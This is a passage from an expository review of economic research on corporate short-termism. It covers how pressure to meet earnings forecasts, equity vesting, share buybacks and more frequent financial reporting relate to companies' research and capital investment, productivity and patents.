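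In his June 2017 draft, Terry took the penalty for missing a forecast as given and assumed that managers had no desire to do excess research. He found that the pressure lowered company value by about 1%, the opposite of the published result. Both versions found slower research growth at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. In the draft, the difference was 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. The draft covered more companies over an earlier period and used forecasts from the middle of the year.

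The draft is also known for a larger estimate of lost growth, which its abstract gives as 0.1% a year. But its detailed results show growth of 2.25% with earnings targets and 2.31% without them, a difference of 0.06 percentage points, close to the published estimate of 0.047. Over a century, a 0.06-point difference would leave output about 6% lower.

In the draft, growth fell because research spending became about 23% more volatile, although its average hardly changed. Managers cut research in bad years and made up for it in good ones. Research has diminishing returns, so uneven funding produces less innovation for the same money. If innovation rises with the square root of spending, for example, a laboratory that gets $80 million one year and $120 million the next will produce about 0.5% less than one that gets $100 million in both. In the 2023 version, the pressure to meet forecasts also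 lowers the average level of research.

Two rather different models imply similar losses of growth, which is mildly reassuring, though both assume that growth depends on research by companies like those in the data. Terry's published estimates range from 0.018 to 0.06 points, depending on his assumptions. The estimated loss fell by half, to 0.023 points, when he allowed for differences in the quality of companies' research, which managers know more about than analysts do. It was 0.06 points when he used only companies that spend heavily on research and 0.021 points when he used only the others.

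The published model also leaves out much of what determines research budgets. The correlation between research growth and sales growth is 0.67 in the model but only 0.17 in the data. Companies evidently change research spending for many reasons that have little to do with demand or forecasts, so the estimated costs are less certain than their reported precision implies.

The effect on welfare depends heavily on what managers do wrong. In Terry's 2017 draft, consumers always lose when managers are extravagant. The draft also considers lazy managers. Fear of missing a forecast can make them work harder, and consumers then typically gain from the extra output even though growth is slower.

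Other theorists doubt that the pressure benefits companies at all. *The short-termism trap* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes a model in which companies compete to please informed investors who don't plan to hold their shares for long. Attracting these investors makes share prices more accurate, but the competition can cost companies more than the accuracy is worth. Some companies may stay private to avoid this competition.

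### Prices and employees at the same threshold

Managers can also reach a forecast by buying back shares, which raises earnings per share, or by raising prices, which increases profit now but may drive customers away later. *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2025) applied Terry's regression to markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. It used data on about 2,200 US companies from 1990 to 2019.

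Markup growth was 1.36 points higher at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it (standard error 0.63). Errico and colleagues also measured how positively chief executives spoke about their customer base on calls with investors. Two years later, their tone had worsened by almost 10 points more at the companies that just met the forecast. That result comes from only 1,770 observations, but it fits the idea that these companies had gained profit at the expense of customers.

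Accounting could explain some of the difference in markups. Researchers can't see most companies' prices, so they estimate markups from sales and the cost of goods sold. Overproduction, which Roychowdhury studied, lowers the recorded cost of each unit sold, so a company's markup can appear to rise even if its prices don't. *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2023), an earlier draft based on quarterly results, provides some evidence against this explanation. At companies that just met the forecast, sales grew faster and the cost of goods sold did not fall.

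To estimate the effect on consumers, Errico and colleagues adapted Terry's model. In their version, managers enjoy running a large company, so they keep prices too low to attract customers, and boards again discipline them by punishing missed forecasts. The penalties raise the average markup by about 0.2% and company value by about 0.9%. Consumers pay higher prices but also own the companies, and the extra profit more than compensates them, so real consumption rises by 0.07%.

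Errico and colleagues measure their 1.2% rise in "lifetime utility" on a different scale from Terry's 1.1% loss of welfare, the figure they contrast it with. Terry expresses the loss as the change in consumption that people would find equally bad. On that scale, the gain from higher markups is only about 0.07%. Even this gain depends on every household owning an equal share of every company, but many of the people who pay the higher prices own few shares or none.

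The estimated effect on consumers also changed completely between drafts. In the 2023 version, Errico and colleagues found that short-term pressure raised markups by 8% and lowered consumer welfare by 4%. The difference in markup growth between firms that just met forecasts and firms that just missed them was 0.8 points in that draft and 1.36 in the later one, so this evidence changed much less than the conclusion. Whether consumers gain or lose in these estimates depends mainly on how the researchers model the rest of the economy.

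Companies may also reach forecasts in ways that harm their employees. *Does Meeting Financial Expectations Boost Employee Satisfaction?* reports that job satisfaction was higher at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, after controlling for financial performance. The difference disappeared at companies that reached the forecast through overwork, layoffs or violations of labour law.

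## What happens afterwards to firms that cut, and whether investors notice

Cutting research to hit a target is not always a mistake. In Terry's model, some of the research that managers drop under pressure wasn't worth doing. A cut can also be too small to matter. Gerakos and colleagues assume that managers would normally spend until the last dollar brings in only a dollar of later sales, so cutting that dollar costs the company almost nothing. Each further dollar cut costs more, because the company loses spending with a higher return.

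With the cost they use as an illustration, a company with $200 million of assets that cuts spending by $2 million loses $2.2 million of sales the next year, leaving it $200,000 worse off. If it cuts only $1 million, it loses $1.05 million of sales and is $50,000 worse off, so halving the cut reduces the damage by three-quarters. Losses this small would be almost impossible to find in company accounts. Researchers who follow companies after a cut can therefore only hope to detect larger mistakes, and they disagree about whether they have found any.

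### A higher share price, then a reversal

Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of Cents*, compared companies that had low-quality earnings and just beat analysts' forecasts to companies that had high-quality earnings and just missed them. Earnings were low quality if the company had made unusually generous accounting estimates and held back spending on research or advertising. The shares of the companies that beat forecasts did better at first, but worse over three years.

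We would expect this if investors took the earnings at face value and only later discovered how the company had produced them. Companies that cut discretionary spending to beat the forecast also issued more new shares afterwards, and their insiders sold more of their own. Both bring in more money when the price is temporarily high, so the pattern suggests that some executives knew it was. Existing shareholders may therefore not bear the whole cost of a cut, since anyone who buys at the inflated price bears part of it.

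The reversal is weaker evidence that the spending cuts did any damage. Tong and Zhang (2024) point out in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* that Bhojraj and colleagues counted earnings as low quality if accruals were above that year's median and the change in research or advertising spending was below its median. A company that raised its research budget by 8% would therefore count as having held back if the median company raised its budget by 10%. Accruals also reverse in later years, which could account for some of the disappointment.

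*The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings benchmarks* (Al-Shattarat, Hussainey and Al-Shattarat, 2022) cites work by Mizik, who found that companies that raised their earnings by cutting marketing and research later had lower share returns and weaker financial performance. It also cites Leggett and colleagues, who found that companies that cut discretionary spending to reach a target later earned lower returns on their assets and generated less cash.

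### Companies that cut and then did better

*The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance* (Gunny, 2010) found the opposite. Gunny looked for companies that seemed to have raised profit by cutting research or overheads, timing the sale of assets, or discounting and overproducing. Companies that had just met the target of avoiding a loss or a fall in profit were more likely to show signs of cutting research or overheads, or of manipulating production. Those that used these methods to meet the target later performed better than companies that just met or missed it without them.

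Gunny offers two interpretations. One is that reaching the target brings real advantages, which could include better terms from a bank or more confidence among customers. The other is that it signals to investors that managers expect a good year, much as in Aghamolla and colleagues' explanation of research cuts after the mutual fund scandal. A company that expects a good year can afford to postpone some research because it will soon have the money to catch up, whereas postponing research does more harm to a company that expects another bad year.

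Neither interpretation implies that cutting research improves a company's products. If the cuts signal strength, the companies that cut do better later because they were stronger to begin with. Suppose a strong company would earn $100 million next year without cutting research and $97 million if it cut, while a weak company that doesn't cut will earn $80 million. The company that cut will earn $17 million more than the weak one, even though the cut cost it $3 million. Gunny's result is therefore good evidence that most of these companies were not hiding a business in decline, but it doesn't show that the cuts cost them nothing.

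Al-Shattarat and colleagues found the same pattern in UK companies between 2009 and 2015, and also found that companies that manipulated their operations without reaching a target did worse afterwards. This fits the signalling explanation, because a company that cuts and still falls short sends no good signal. But ordinary business trouble could also explain it, since a company that cuts heavily and still can't match last year's profit probably has serious problems.

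The choice of target may explain part of the disagreement. Gunny and Al-Shattarat and colleagues used zero and the previous year's profit, while Bhojraj and colleagues used analysts' forecasts. Beyer, Nabar and Rapley (2018) suggest that some companies are signalling good prospects and others are acting opportunistically. If so, the average result depends on which kind is more common in the sample.

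### Cuts that a company reverses the next year

Srivastava (2019), in *Improving the measures of real earnings management*, also criticises measures like Roychowdhury's for counting differences in business strategy as earnings management. If companies that always keep their overheads low also earn good profits, such measures could produce Gunny's result even if no one had cut anything.

To help distinguish cuts made to raise earnings from cuts made for other reasons, Vorst (2016), in *Real Earnings Management and Long-Term Operating Performance*, checked what companies spent the year after a cut. Suppose two companies would each be expected to spend $10 million a year on research, and both spend $7 million this year. Next year, one goes back to $10 million and the other stays at $7 million. The second may have changed its strategy or run out of promising projects. Those explanations are less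 likely for the first, because it soon decided that the research was worth paying for again. Vorst therefore treats a quick reversal as a sign that managers cut spending to raise earnings in the year of the cut.

On average, companies that reversed their cuts had weaker operating performance later. Lasting cuts were not linked to poor results, probably because many of them were sensible responses to a change in the business. This partly reconciles the earlier studies, because a sample that mixes both kinds of cut could show good later performance even if the temporary cuts were harmful. Vorst also found that the results varied widely with managers' incentives and with the costs and benefits of cutting.

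The method has its own errors. A company may finish one large project in the autumn and start the next a year later, which looks like a cut and a reversal. A company under pressure every year may never restore its budget, so the method would miss what could be the most damaging cuts. Accounting adds another difficulty. A company that restores its research budget has higher expenses from then on, so its reported profit can look disappointing for several years simply because it is investing again.

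Patents avoid that last problem, because no accounting rule affects them. In *The Real Effects of Real Earnings Management*, Bereskin, Hsu and Rotenberg (2018) linked research cuts that looked like earnings management to weaker patent records in later years. In Terry's sample, companies that just met forecasts also had slower patent growth. Fewer patents needn't mean a loss for shareholders, since the abandoned research might have cost more than it earned. But these results suggest that companies did more than move research spending from December to January, since that should have had very little effect on their patents.

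Averages may also be a poor guide to the danger. *Making the Numbers?* presents a model to explain why companies that sacrifice long-term investment to manage earnings are often rewarded and only occasionally suffer a disaster. Suppose, for example, that 95 companies in 100 gain 1% of their value by postponing repairs, and the other five have a breakdown that costs them 30%. The companies lose about half a percent on average, but most gain, so a researcher with a small sample could easily conclude that postponing repairs raises a company's value.

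### How share prices respond when a research cut is announced

Tong and Zhang tested whether investors notice research cuts when they happen. Like Bushee, they started with US companies whose profit before research and tax had fallen by an amount that a research cut could reverse. They limited the fall to 20% of the previous year's research budget, so a company that had spent $10 million on research qualified if this profit fell by up to $2 million. When the fall was larger, only about 13% of companies cut research, presumably because reaching the target had become too difficult.

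Tong and Zhang then compared two groups of cases from between 1996 and 2017. In 825 cases, a company cut research and at least matched the previous year's profit. In 1,753 others, a company fell short of it without cutting research. They also checked by hand that investors could see the research figure on the day a company announced its earnings, because companies often publish their full accounts weeks later.

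| | Cut research and reached last year's profit | Did not cut and fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Median earnings per share, compared with analysts' latest forecast | 4 cents above | 1 cent below |
| Average share return over the five days around the announcement | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| The same return minus that of the market | −0.9% | +0.2% |

The companies that cut research had better earnings news, but their shares still did worse. After controlling for the earnings surprise, company size and other news released at the same time, Tong and Zhang found a gap in returns of 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, or about $15 million for a company worth $1 billion.

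The penalty was 1.8 or 1.9 points at companies where institutions held an above-average share of the stock, and too small to distinguish from zero at the others. Tong and Zhang left out quasi-indexers, which have little reason to study any one company. They included the transient institutions that Bushee linked to research cuts, but the result was the same when they counted only dedicated institutions.

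There was also no penalty at companies that had probably invested too much already. Tong and Zhang identified these by Tobin's Q, which divides a company's market value by the book value of its assets. A result of 1 or less means investors think the money spent on those assets has created no extra value. The lack of a penalty suggests that investors were judging whether the research was worth keeping, rather than simply disliking cuts.

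The share price may have fallen for another reason, however. If managers cut research because their best projects had failed, investors would mark down the shares even if the managers had no target in mind. To exclude such cases, Tong and Zhang kept only companies that beat the previous year's earnings per share by less than one, two or three cents, since these were more likely to have been aiming at it. The gap was still between 1.5 and 2.7 points. They also compared companies that had cut research and barely beaten the previous year's earnings with others that had cut research but didn't need to, because their profit before research had risen. The first group again did worse, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. This is a useful check because both groups had cut research, but the second group also had an improving business. Tong and Zhang accept that they can't fully rule out unmeasured differences.

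Another reason for caution is that the size of the change in research spending made no detectable difference after allowing for whether a company was in the group that cut. If investors were pricing the lost research, larger cuts should have led to larger falls. Investors may instead have been reacting to what a cut implied about the company, although the two measures overlap so much that the test may have been unable to separate them.

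Earlier evidence on share prices mostly concerns increases in research. Tong and Zhang cite several studies in which share prices rose when companies announced more research, in one study even when earnings were disappointing. According to Tong and Zhang, García Osma and Young's UK study also found that a rise in profit increased a company's share returns less when it probably came from a research cut.

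This is hard to reconcile with the short-run gain that Bhojraj and colleagues found. Tong and Zhang attribute the difference to how the earlier study identified myopic companies. The results may also differ because a company's total research spending was in the announcement, whereas a generous accounting estimate is much harder to spot. A penalty for visible research cuts therefore doesn't mean that investors would notice cuts to training or safety inspections.

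### Bonuses at companies that cut

If investors mark down the shares of companies that cut research to reach a target, managers need some other reason to cut. Tong and Zhang suggest that the reason is pay. Chief executives of companies that cut research received significantly higher annual bonuses and total pay than those of companies that didn't cut and missed the target. Boards usually base bonuses on some measure of profit, and the formula seldom treats profit gained by cutting research differently from other profit.

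A chief executive's bonus can easily exceed what he loses when the share price falls. If he owns $5 million of his company's shares, a 1.5% drop costs him about $75,000, so he gains overall if reaching the target adds more than that to his bonus. If many chief executives are in that position, bonuses matter more than the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey admitted.

The higher bonuses show that boards rewarded these chief executives, or at least didn't penalise them, but not that the executives cut research to get the money. Reaching last year's profit raises most bonuses whatever the manager's motive. Al-Shattarat and colleagues cite a study by Eldenburg and colleagues, who found that in California's non-profit hospitals, real earnings management was followed by worse operating performance where managers' pay depended more on results. These hospitals have no share price to protect,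 so stock market pressure can't be the explanation.

### What long-run profits and valuations can rule out

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism has done much harm. Bonett (2018), *Stock Market Short-Termism*, a working paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out Kaplan's argument and adds to it. American corporate profits rose to record levels after the 1980s, when critics warned that companies were neglecting the future to please the stock market. If the critics had been right, profits should have suffered by the 2000s for lack of investment.

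Kaplan also cites share prices as evidence that investors are not impatient. When he wrote, the median company in the S&P 500 was worth about 25 times its annual earnings, compared with a historical figure of 15, so investors were paying more for future profits. They also bought shares in unprofitable companies. Only 4% of the biotechnology companies that went public between 2013 and 2016 were profitable at the time. And if listed companies were passing up good investments, private equity funds could buy those companies, make the investments and earn exceptional returns, but Kaplan finds no sign that they have.

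Bonett adds that private research spending has grown faster than the US economy, and that US companies spend nearly twice as large a share of their income on research as European companies do. He thinks it implausible that Google or Amazon would be worth more if they did less research.

These facts are strong evidence against the most alarming version of the theory, in which most listed companies underinvest badly and the damage accumulates for decades, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect. Terry estimates the lost growth at 0.047 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 1.6% smaller after 35 years. Nobody could detect a loss that small in a chart of corporate profits, which also depend on taxes, interest rates and competition. Profits would not reflect the whole loss anyway, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company.

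High valuations have other explanations too. Interest rates fell for decades after the early 1980s, which raised the present value of distant profits even if investors became no more patient. The rise in research spending partly reflects the growth of research-intensive industries, and the total might have risen faster without pressure from earnings targets.

The loss-making biotechnology companies provide little evidence about earnings targets, because a company that expects to lose $80 million can't break even by cutting its laboratory supplies. Its investors judge it mainly on its drug trials, but they could still punish another company for missing its forecast by a cent.

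The private equity argument is harder to answer, since it doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. But a fund usually has to pay well above the market price to take over a listed company. In Terry's 2017 draft, the pressure to meet forecasts lowered company value by only about 1%, far too little to cover that premium. A loss of that size could therefore persist at thousands of companies without giving any fund a reason to buy them.

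## Investment when executives' shares vest or firms buy back stock

Tong and Zhang found that boards paid more to chief executives who cut research and reached the target, but they did not show that the executives made the cuts for the money. Boards consider the company's prospects when they set pay, and those prospects also affect how much research is worth doing. Other researchers have therefore looked for pressure whose timing had little to do with current prospects.

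### Why old share grants give a usable test

Companies pay executives partly in shares and in options (rights to buy shares at a set price). An executive usually can't sell the shares or use the options until they vest, which typically takes three to five years. Vesting can give an executive more reason to care about the current share price. Because boards set vesting dates years ahead, this can happen regardless of the company's prospects at the time.

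Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used this idea to measure how much a chief executive cares about the current share price. His total shareholding is a poor measure because it includes shares he plans to keep for years, which give him a reason to protect the company's long-run value. His share sales are also unreliable, because a chief executive who privately learns bad news may sell shares and cut investment.

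Vesting matters only if executives sell soon afterwards, and they have several reasons to do so. Most have too much of their wealth in one company. They also owe tax on restricted shares when the shares vest. And many companies require executives to hold a minimum amount of vested stock, so newly vested shares let them sell some without falling below the minimum.

### Slower investment in quarters when shares vest

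Edmans and colleagues studied 2,043 US companies, excluding financial firms and utilities, over fiscal years 2007 to 2010. They calculated the value of the shares and options that vested for each chief executive in each quarter. The average was $785,000, but nothing vested in 62% of quarters. They then tested whether investment grew more slowly when more equity vested, controlling for growth prospects, finances, other pay and lasting differences between companies.

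In the study, when vesting equity was one standard deviation ($2.3 million) higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares in the same quarter. Growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of assets at an annual rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. That reduction equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. The $2.3 million increase in vesting equity is close to the difference between a quarter when nothing vests and an average quarter when something does.

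Research made up between about a quarter and two-fifths of the fall in investment, depending on how Edmans and colleagues measured capital spending. Capital spending's large share is a little surprising, because cancelling a machine saves little depreciation at first. They point out that it also saves cash or avoids debt, which reduces interest costs and makes the company look financially stronger.

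The slowdown coincided with companies more often just meeting or narrowly beating analysts' forecasts. A company with one standard deviation more vesting equity was 4 percentage points more likely to match the forecast or beat it by no more than a cent; the average likelihood was 11.1%. It was no more likely to beat the forecast by a wider margin.

A company announces its earnings after the quarter ends, so a chief executive who sells shares during the quarter gains only if the good news gets out early. It seems to have done so, because when more equity vested, analysts raised their forecasts during the quarter and companies issued more positive guidance. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5% after such guidance, and chief executives sold an average of $958,000 of shares in the following 20 trading days, which implies a gain of about $24,000 each.

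This is a small reward for distorting a company's investment. Edmans and colleagues reply that executives have taken bigger risks for similar sums. In the early 1990s, the typical gain from well-timed option grants, which later research attributed to illegal backdating, was about $17,000 to $23,000 in 2008 dollars. The average chief executive in their sample also had $5.7 million of unvested equity, so a cut that seriously damaged the company would have cost him far more than he gained. One should therefore expect only a small effect from a rational executive, but an effect that small explains little of why research budgets differ.

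The evidence is also weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. When Edmans and colleagues used the level, only one of their five measures was statistically significant at 5%. They suggest this is because slowing recruitment is easier than dismissing staff or closing a programme.

#### Could someone have chosen the dates?

Edmans and colleagues still found a link between vesting and investment when they counted only grants made at least two years earlier. This makes it unlikely that boards had scheduled shares to vest when they expected good projects to run out, because few boards could predict a weak quarter that far ahead. The results also held for grants that vest simply with time. An investment cut can't trigger these, as it could with grants that vest when a company reaches a profit goal.

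Seasonal habits are harder to exclude. Among companies that granted restricted stock more than once, 83% had repeated grants in the same month, so their shares tend to vest at the same time each year. If a company also slows its spending at that time of year, vesting and investment will move together even if the chief executive ignores the share price. Edmans and colleagues controlled for seasonal patterns common to all companies, but not for those of individual companies. They also found that investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, which they interpret as a sign that chief executives had postponed worthwhile projects, but a seasonal pattern would produce the same recovery.

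### When hundreds of companies let options vest early

A change in accounting rules provides a test that doesn't depend on the usual vesting calendar. In December 2004 the FASB adopted FAS 123-R, which made companies subtract the value of stock options from their profits. The rule also covered options granted earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on these by making them vest before the rule took effect.

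Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that moved their executives' vesting dates earlier. The companies did so mainly to avoid an accounting expense, but the change also let executives profit much sooner from a higher share price. Chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

Companies that chose to accelerate vesting may have differed from those that didn't, so Ladika and Sautner used differences in when the rule took effect for each company. It applied from a company's first fiscal year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended on 30 June had to comply from 1 July 2005, while one whose year ended on 31 May had until June 2006 because its new year began two weeks before the cut-off. Companies with year-ends from June to December were therefore more likely to accelerate vesting in 2005, and the others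 in 2006. Most had chosen their fiscal year long before anyone proposed the rule.

Ladika and Sautner found that accelerated vesting led companies to cut research and capital spending, by a combined $14 million at the median accelerating company. These companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

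The size of the cut is less certain than its direction. Ladika and Sautner's 2014 draft estimated a cut of only $3 million, and the fall in research was not statistically significant. The $3 million covered capital spending alone and came from comparing each company with its industry. The later figure includes research, but it is very large. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) reports that it equals 41% of the average investment rate before the rule.

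Executives probably influenced the decision to accelerate vesting. In *Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R*, Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam (2009) found that companies were more likely to do this if they had fewer large shareholders or if their top five officers held more of the options. Share prices also tended to fall before the new vesting dates and rise afterwards, which made Choudhary and colleagues suspect that some companies had backdated them.

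Using the fiscal calendar reduces this problem, because executives didn't choose their company's year-end with the rule in mind. In the draft, Ladika and Sautner also found no link between the calendar and investment in the years before the rule. But their estimate applies only to companies that were willing to accelerate vesting, and these seem to have had weaker oversight than most. In the draft, they found cuts only in less competitive industries, and mostly at companies that few analysts covered. The effect could be much smaller at other companies.

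Early vesting also meant that executives forfeited less equity if they left. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* reports that chief executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21% after companies accelerated vesting. Sautner suggests that some left before the costs of the investment cuts appeared. But a chief executive who expects to leave may also start fewer projects because he won't be there to run them, so some of the fall in investment may have been unrelated to the share price.

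### Chief executives near retirement

In *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991), Dechow and Sloan found that companies in research-intensive industries spent less on research in a chief executive's final years. Cutting research can raise departing executives' last bonuses, while any benefit from the research will probably come after they leave. Spending fell less when executives owned more of the company's shares, which they might still hold after retiring.

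Later studies gave mixed results. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) concluded that much of the change in research spending around a chief executive's departure reflected earlier poor performance, which can cause both the cuts and the departure. Cheng (2004) found that boards tied pay more closely to research spending as chief executives approached retirement. If boards adjust pay to prevent cuts, researchers may find none even though executives would otherwise have made them.

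Edmans and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They linked vesting to cuts in one measure of total investment among the older half of chief executives but not among the younger half. The difference between the groups was not significant for another measure of total investment. The median age was 54, so many of the "older" executives were also years from retirement.

### How a buyback raises earnings per share

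A company can raise its earnings per share without raising its profit, by reducing the number of shares. Suppose it has 100 million shares and will earn $49 million, or $0.49 a share, when analysts forecast $0.50. If it buys back 2 million shares, it divides the same $49 million among 98 million shares and reports $0.50. (This ignores the interest it loses on the cash, and the fact that shares bought late in the period count for less.)

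At $10 a share, the buyback costs $20 million. With tax at 21%, the company could gain the same cent per share by cutting about $1.3 million of research. A buyback is therefore an expensive way to meet a forecast, though the shareholders who sell receive the money. It appeals mainly to companies with plenty of cash, because they can do it quickly and without stopping any work. The company may cut investment later if it has to replace the cash.

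### Companies that would have just missed the forecast

Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The real effects of share repurchases*, studied whether companies make up for such buybacks by investing less. Using quarterly data on US companies from 1988 to 2010, they calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with those that would have just met it.

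The chance of a buyback large enough to add at least a cent to earnings per share rose from less than 1.5% to about 3.5% when a company would otherwise have fallen short of the earnings forecast. Almeida and colleagues then compared average spending in the four quarters after the buyback quarter with the four quarters before it. Relative to companies that would have met the forecast anyway, those that would have just missed it cut capital spending by about 10% of the sample average, jobs by 5% and research by 3%. They also held less cash, but didn't borrow more or issue more shares.

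This comparison avoids one problem in Terry's because a company can't choose its group through a buyback, although it can still do so by cutting research. A company that met the forecast by cancelling experiments would count as having met it without a buyback. If many companies did this, the comparison would understate how much research companies cut to meet forecasts.

Almeida and colleagues found few differences between the groups in earlier investment, but the estimated reductions in spending and cash are larger than the buybacks required. For each extra dollar spent on buybacks, the estimates imply that companies spent about $1.20 less on capital investment and 35 cents less on research over the next year, and held about $3.80 less cash. Companies may have continued buying shares for several quarters, while the calculation counts only the first quarter's purchases. Or companies heading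 for a miss may have been weaker in ways that also reduced their cash and investment.

To address the second possibility, Almeida and colleagues looked at companies that had trouble raising money and so could less easily afford buybacks. The link between a looming miss and lower investment was not statistically significant at these companies, which fits the idea that buybacks were the cause. But their capital spending fell by 0.06% of assets, compared with 0.08% at other companies, and the 0.06% estimate is very imprecise. The check therefore provides only modest support for that idea.

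In 1982, US regulators made it easier for companies to buy back shares. Kroen (2021), in *Do myopic firm owners trade off payouts for investment?*, found that companies with more short-term owners then increased their payouts to shareholders by 1% of assets and cut investment by the same amount. The matching amounts make the trade-off easier to believe, but the study concerns pressure from owners in general, not earnings targets.

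### Whether the cuts remove waste

*The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) distinguishes showing that an investment cut does harm from showing what caused the cut. Harm is difficult to show because researchers can see how much a company invests but not how good the abandoned projects were.

Edmans and colleagues reasoned that a chief executive who was cutting waste would probably do so throughout the business. But when more equity vested, they found no change in sales growth or in costs relative to sales. This is weak evidence against waste-cutting, since an executive can drop a bad project without finding cheaper suppliers. They also found that vesting was clearly linked to investment only at companies with fewer large shareholders. This fits Edmans's theory that informed large shareholders make managers more patient, but companies with such shareholders may also have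 had less waste to cut.

Companies that met forecasts through buybacks performed about as well afterwards, on average, as those that met them without needing a buyback, and their share prices responded just as favourably. Research cuts caused by the prospect of missing a forecast also didn't last as long as other research cuts, which would limit the damage. But the minority of companies that cut research in the same quarter as the buyback gained almost nothing in share price from reaching the forecast and were less profitable over the next year. Almeida and colleagues warn that companies choose how to pay for buybacks, so those that cut research may already have been in more trouble.

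The best evidence against the waste explanation comes from individual factories. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used US census data to study companies with an incentive to meet earnings forecasts through buybacks. Productivity fell at these companies, both at individual plants and across the whole company, when it should have risen if they had closed their worst operations first. The researchers attribute the fall to less investment in technology that raises productivity and to poor allocation of resources between plants. An earlier version, *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, found that companies made cuts regardless of how productive each plant was, and that labour unions were one obstacle to more selective cuts. The result may not apply to research, because companies may find it easier to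 choose between research projects than between unionised factories.

Even well-designed pay can lead to wasteful cuts, because the alternatives have drawbacks too. Edmans and colleagues suggest that boards consider longer vesting periods, but these expose executives to more risk, and executives may demand higher pay in return. Longer vesting can also encourage short-termism, as Laux (2011) shows in a model in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*. A chief executive in the model might lose his job before his options vest, and the more he stands to lose, the more reason he has to favour projects that produce quick results.

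## Investment when firms report more often or go public

Unlike vesting dates, which change the pressure on one executive at a time, reporting rules and stock market listings affect a whole company. If investor pressure makes managers cut investment, companies should invest less when they have to report more often and when they go public.

### From annual to quarterly reports in the United States

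Every US public company now has to report quarterly, so researchers have no half-yearly reporters to compare them with. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) therefore studies the years from 1950 to 1970. The SEC required only annual accounts until 1955, when it added a half-yearly report, and it moved to quarterly reports in 1970. Many companies reported quarterly before the SEC required it, because the New York Stock Exchange asked its companies for quarterly reports in the 1920s. About 90% of its active domestic companies were complying by 1955. The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges didn't press for quarterly reports until 1962.

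Companies began reporting more often at different times, so Kraft and colleagues could compare those that had just switched with those whose reporting frequency stayed the same. In 1970, for example, they could compare a company that the SEC had just moved from two reports a year to four with one that had reported quarterly for decades.

Annual investment fell at the companies that had to report more often, by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the others. Average investment was about 9% of assets, so they cut roughly a sixth to a fifth of it. The reduction lasted at least five years. Investment in the two groups had moved together before the change, and the result held when Kraft and colleagues allowed for events that affected a particular industry or state in a particular year.

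These figures are for fixed assets, such as factories and machinery. Kraft and colleagues considered using research spending but didn't have good enough data for the period.

Cancelling a machine adds little to this year's profit, so managers trying to raise that profit wouldn't have much reason to cut capital spending so deeply. Kraft and colleagues were testing a different kind of myopia, which Gigler and colleagues described in a 2014 model. Suppose a company is considering a plant that will take 18 months to attract customers. If it reports quarterly, investors will see several poor results before the plant makes money, and they won't be able to tell whether the project is slow or bad. A manager who cares about the share price may expect it to fall and decide not to build the plant. With annual reports, investors would see fewer poor results before the good ones arrived.

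Kraft and colleagues distinguish this permanent loss of good projects from the smaller adjustments companies make to reach a particular target. Their study is therefore evidence that investors' attention can make managers short-sighted, but it doesn't test whether managers cut spending because earnings are a cent below a forecast.

#### Lost projects or less waste

After companies began reporting more often, their sales relative to assets and their return on assets fell, and their sales grew more slowly. This suggests that investment did not fall mainly because more frequent reports made it harder for managers to waste money. Less waste should have helped companies produce more from each dollar of assets.

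Slower sales growth is weak evidence of myopia, because a company that stops building bad factories will also grow more slowly. The fall in sales relative to assets is more informative. Kraft and colleagues also found that the cuts came mainly in industries where capital spending takes a long time to raise earnings. Early results would be most misleading in those industries. They found no similar fall in shorter-lived assets, such as inventories and money owed by customers.

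Declining prospects could produce much of the same pattern, but only if they declined at the affected companies just as the rules changed. This concern is greatest for the 1970 change, which came during a US recession. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already reported quarterly, so those that had to change were mostly listed elsewhere and may have been more vulnerable to the recession. Kraft and colleagues matched companies in several ways and got similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

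### Fewer patents after the same changes

In *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation*, Fu, Kraft and colleagues (2020) studied the same American rules between 1951 and 1973 but counted patents, which are a closer measure of research. They compared companies that began to report more often with similar companies in other industries whose reporting didn't change.

Companies that had to report more often filed an average of 1.87 fewer successful patent applications than expected from the comparison group. Their patents received 19.58 fewer citations from other companies and were worth $1.76 million less, judging by how share prices moved when the patents were granted. Fu and colleagues dated each patent by when the company applied for it, which avoids the delay in granting patents that complicated Terry's results. A few companies hold most patents, so the change at a typical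 company could be very different from the average fall of 1.87.

Companies that chose to report more often because investors wanted it had similar declines. This could mean that frequent reporting does the same harm whether or not a rule requires it. It could also mean that companies tend to start reporting more often when their innovation is about to slow for other reasons, such as a shift from inventing products to selling them. This second explanation is less likely to account for the declines at companies that were required to report more often.

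The economy may have lost less innovation than these companies did. Innovation by public companies as a whole dipped around 1970, but innovation by everyone else rose by more. Fu and colleagues treat these totals as descriptive because many other things changed at the time.

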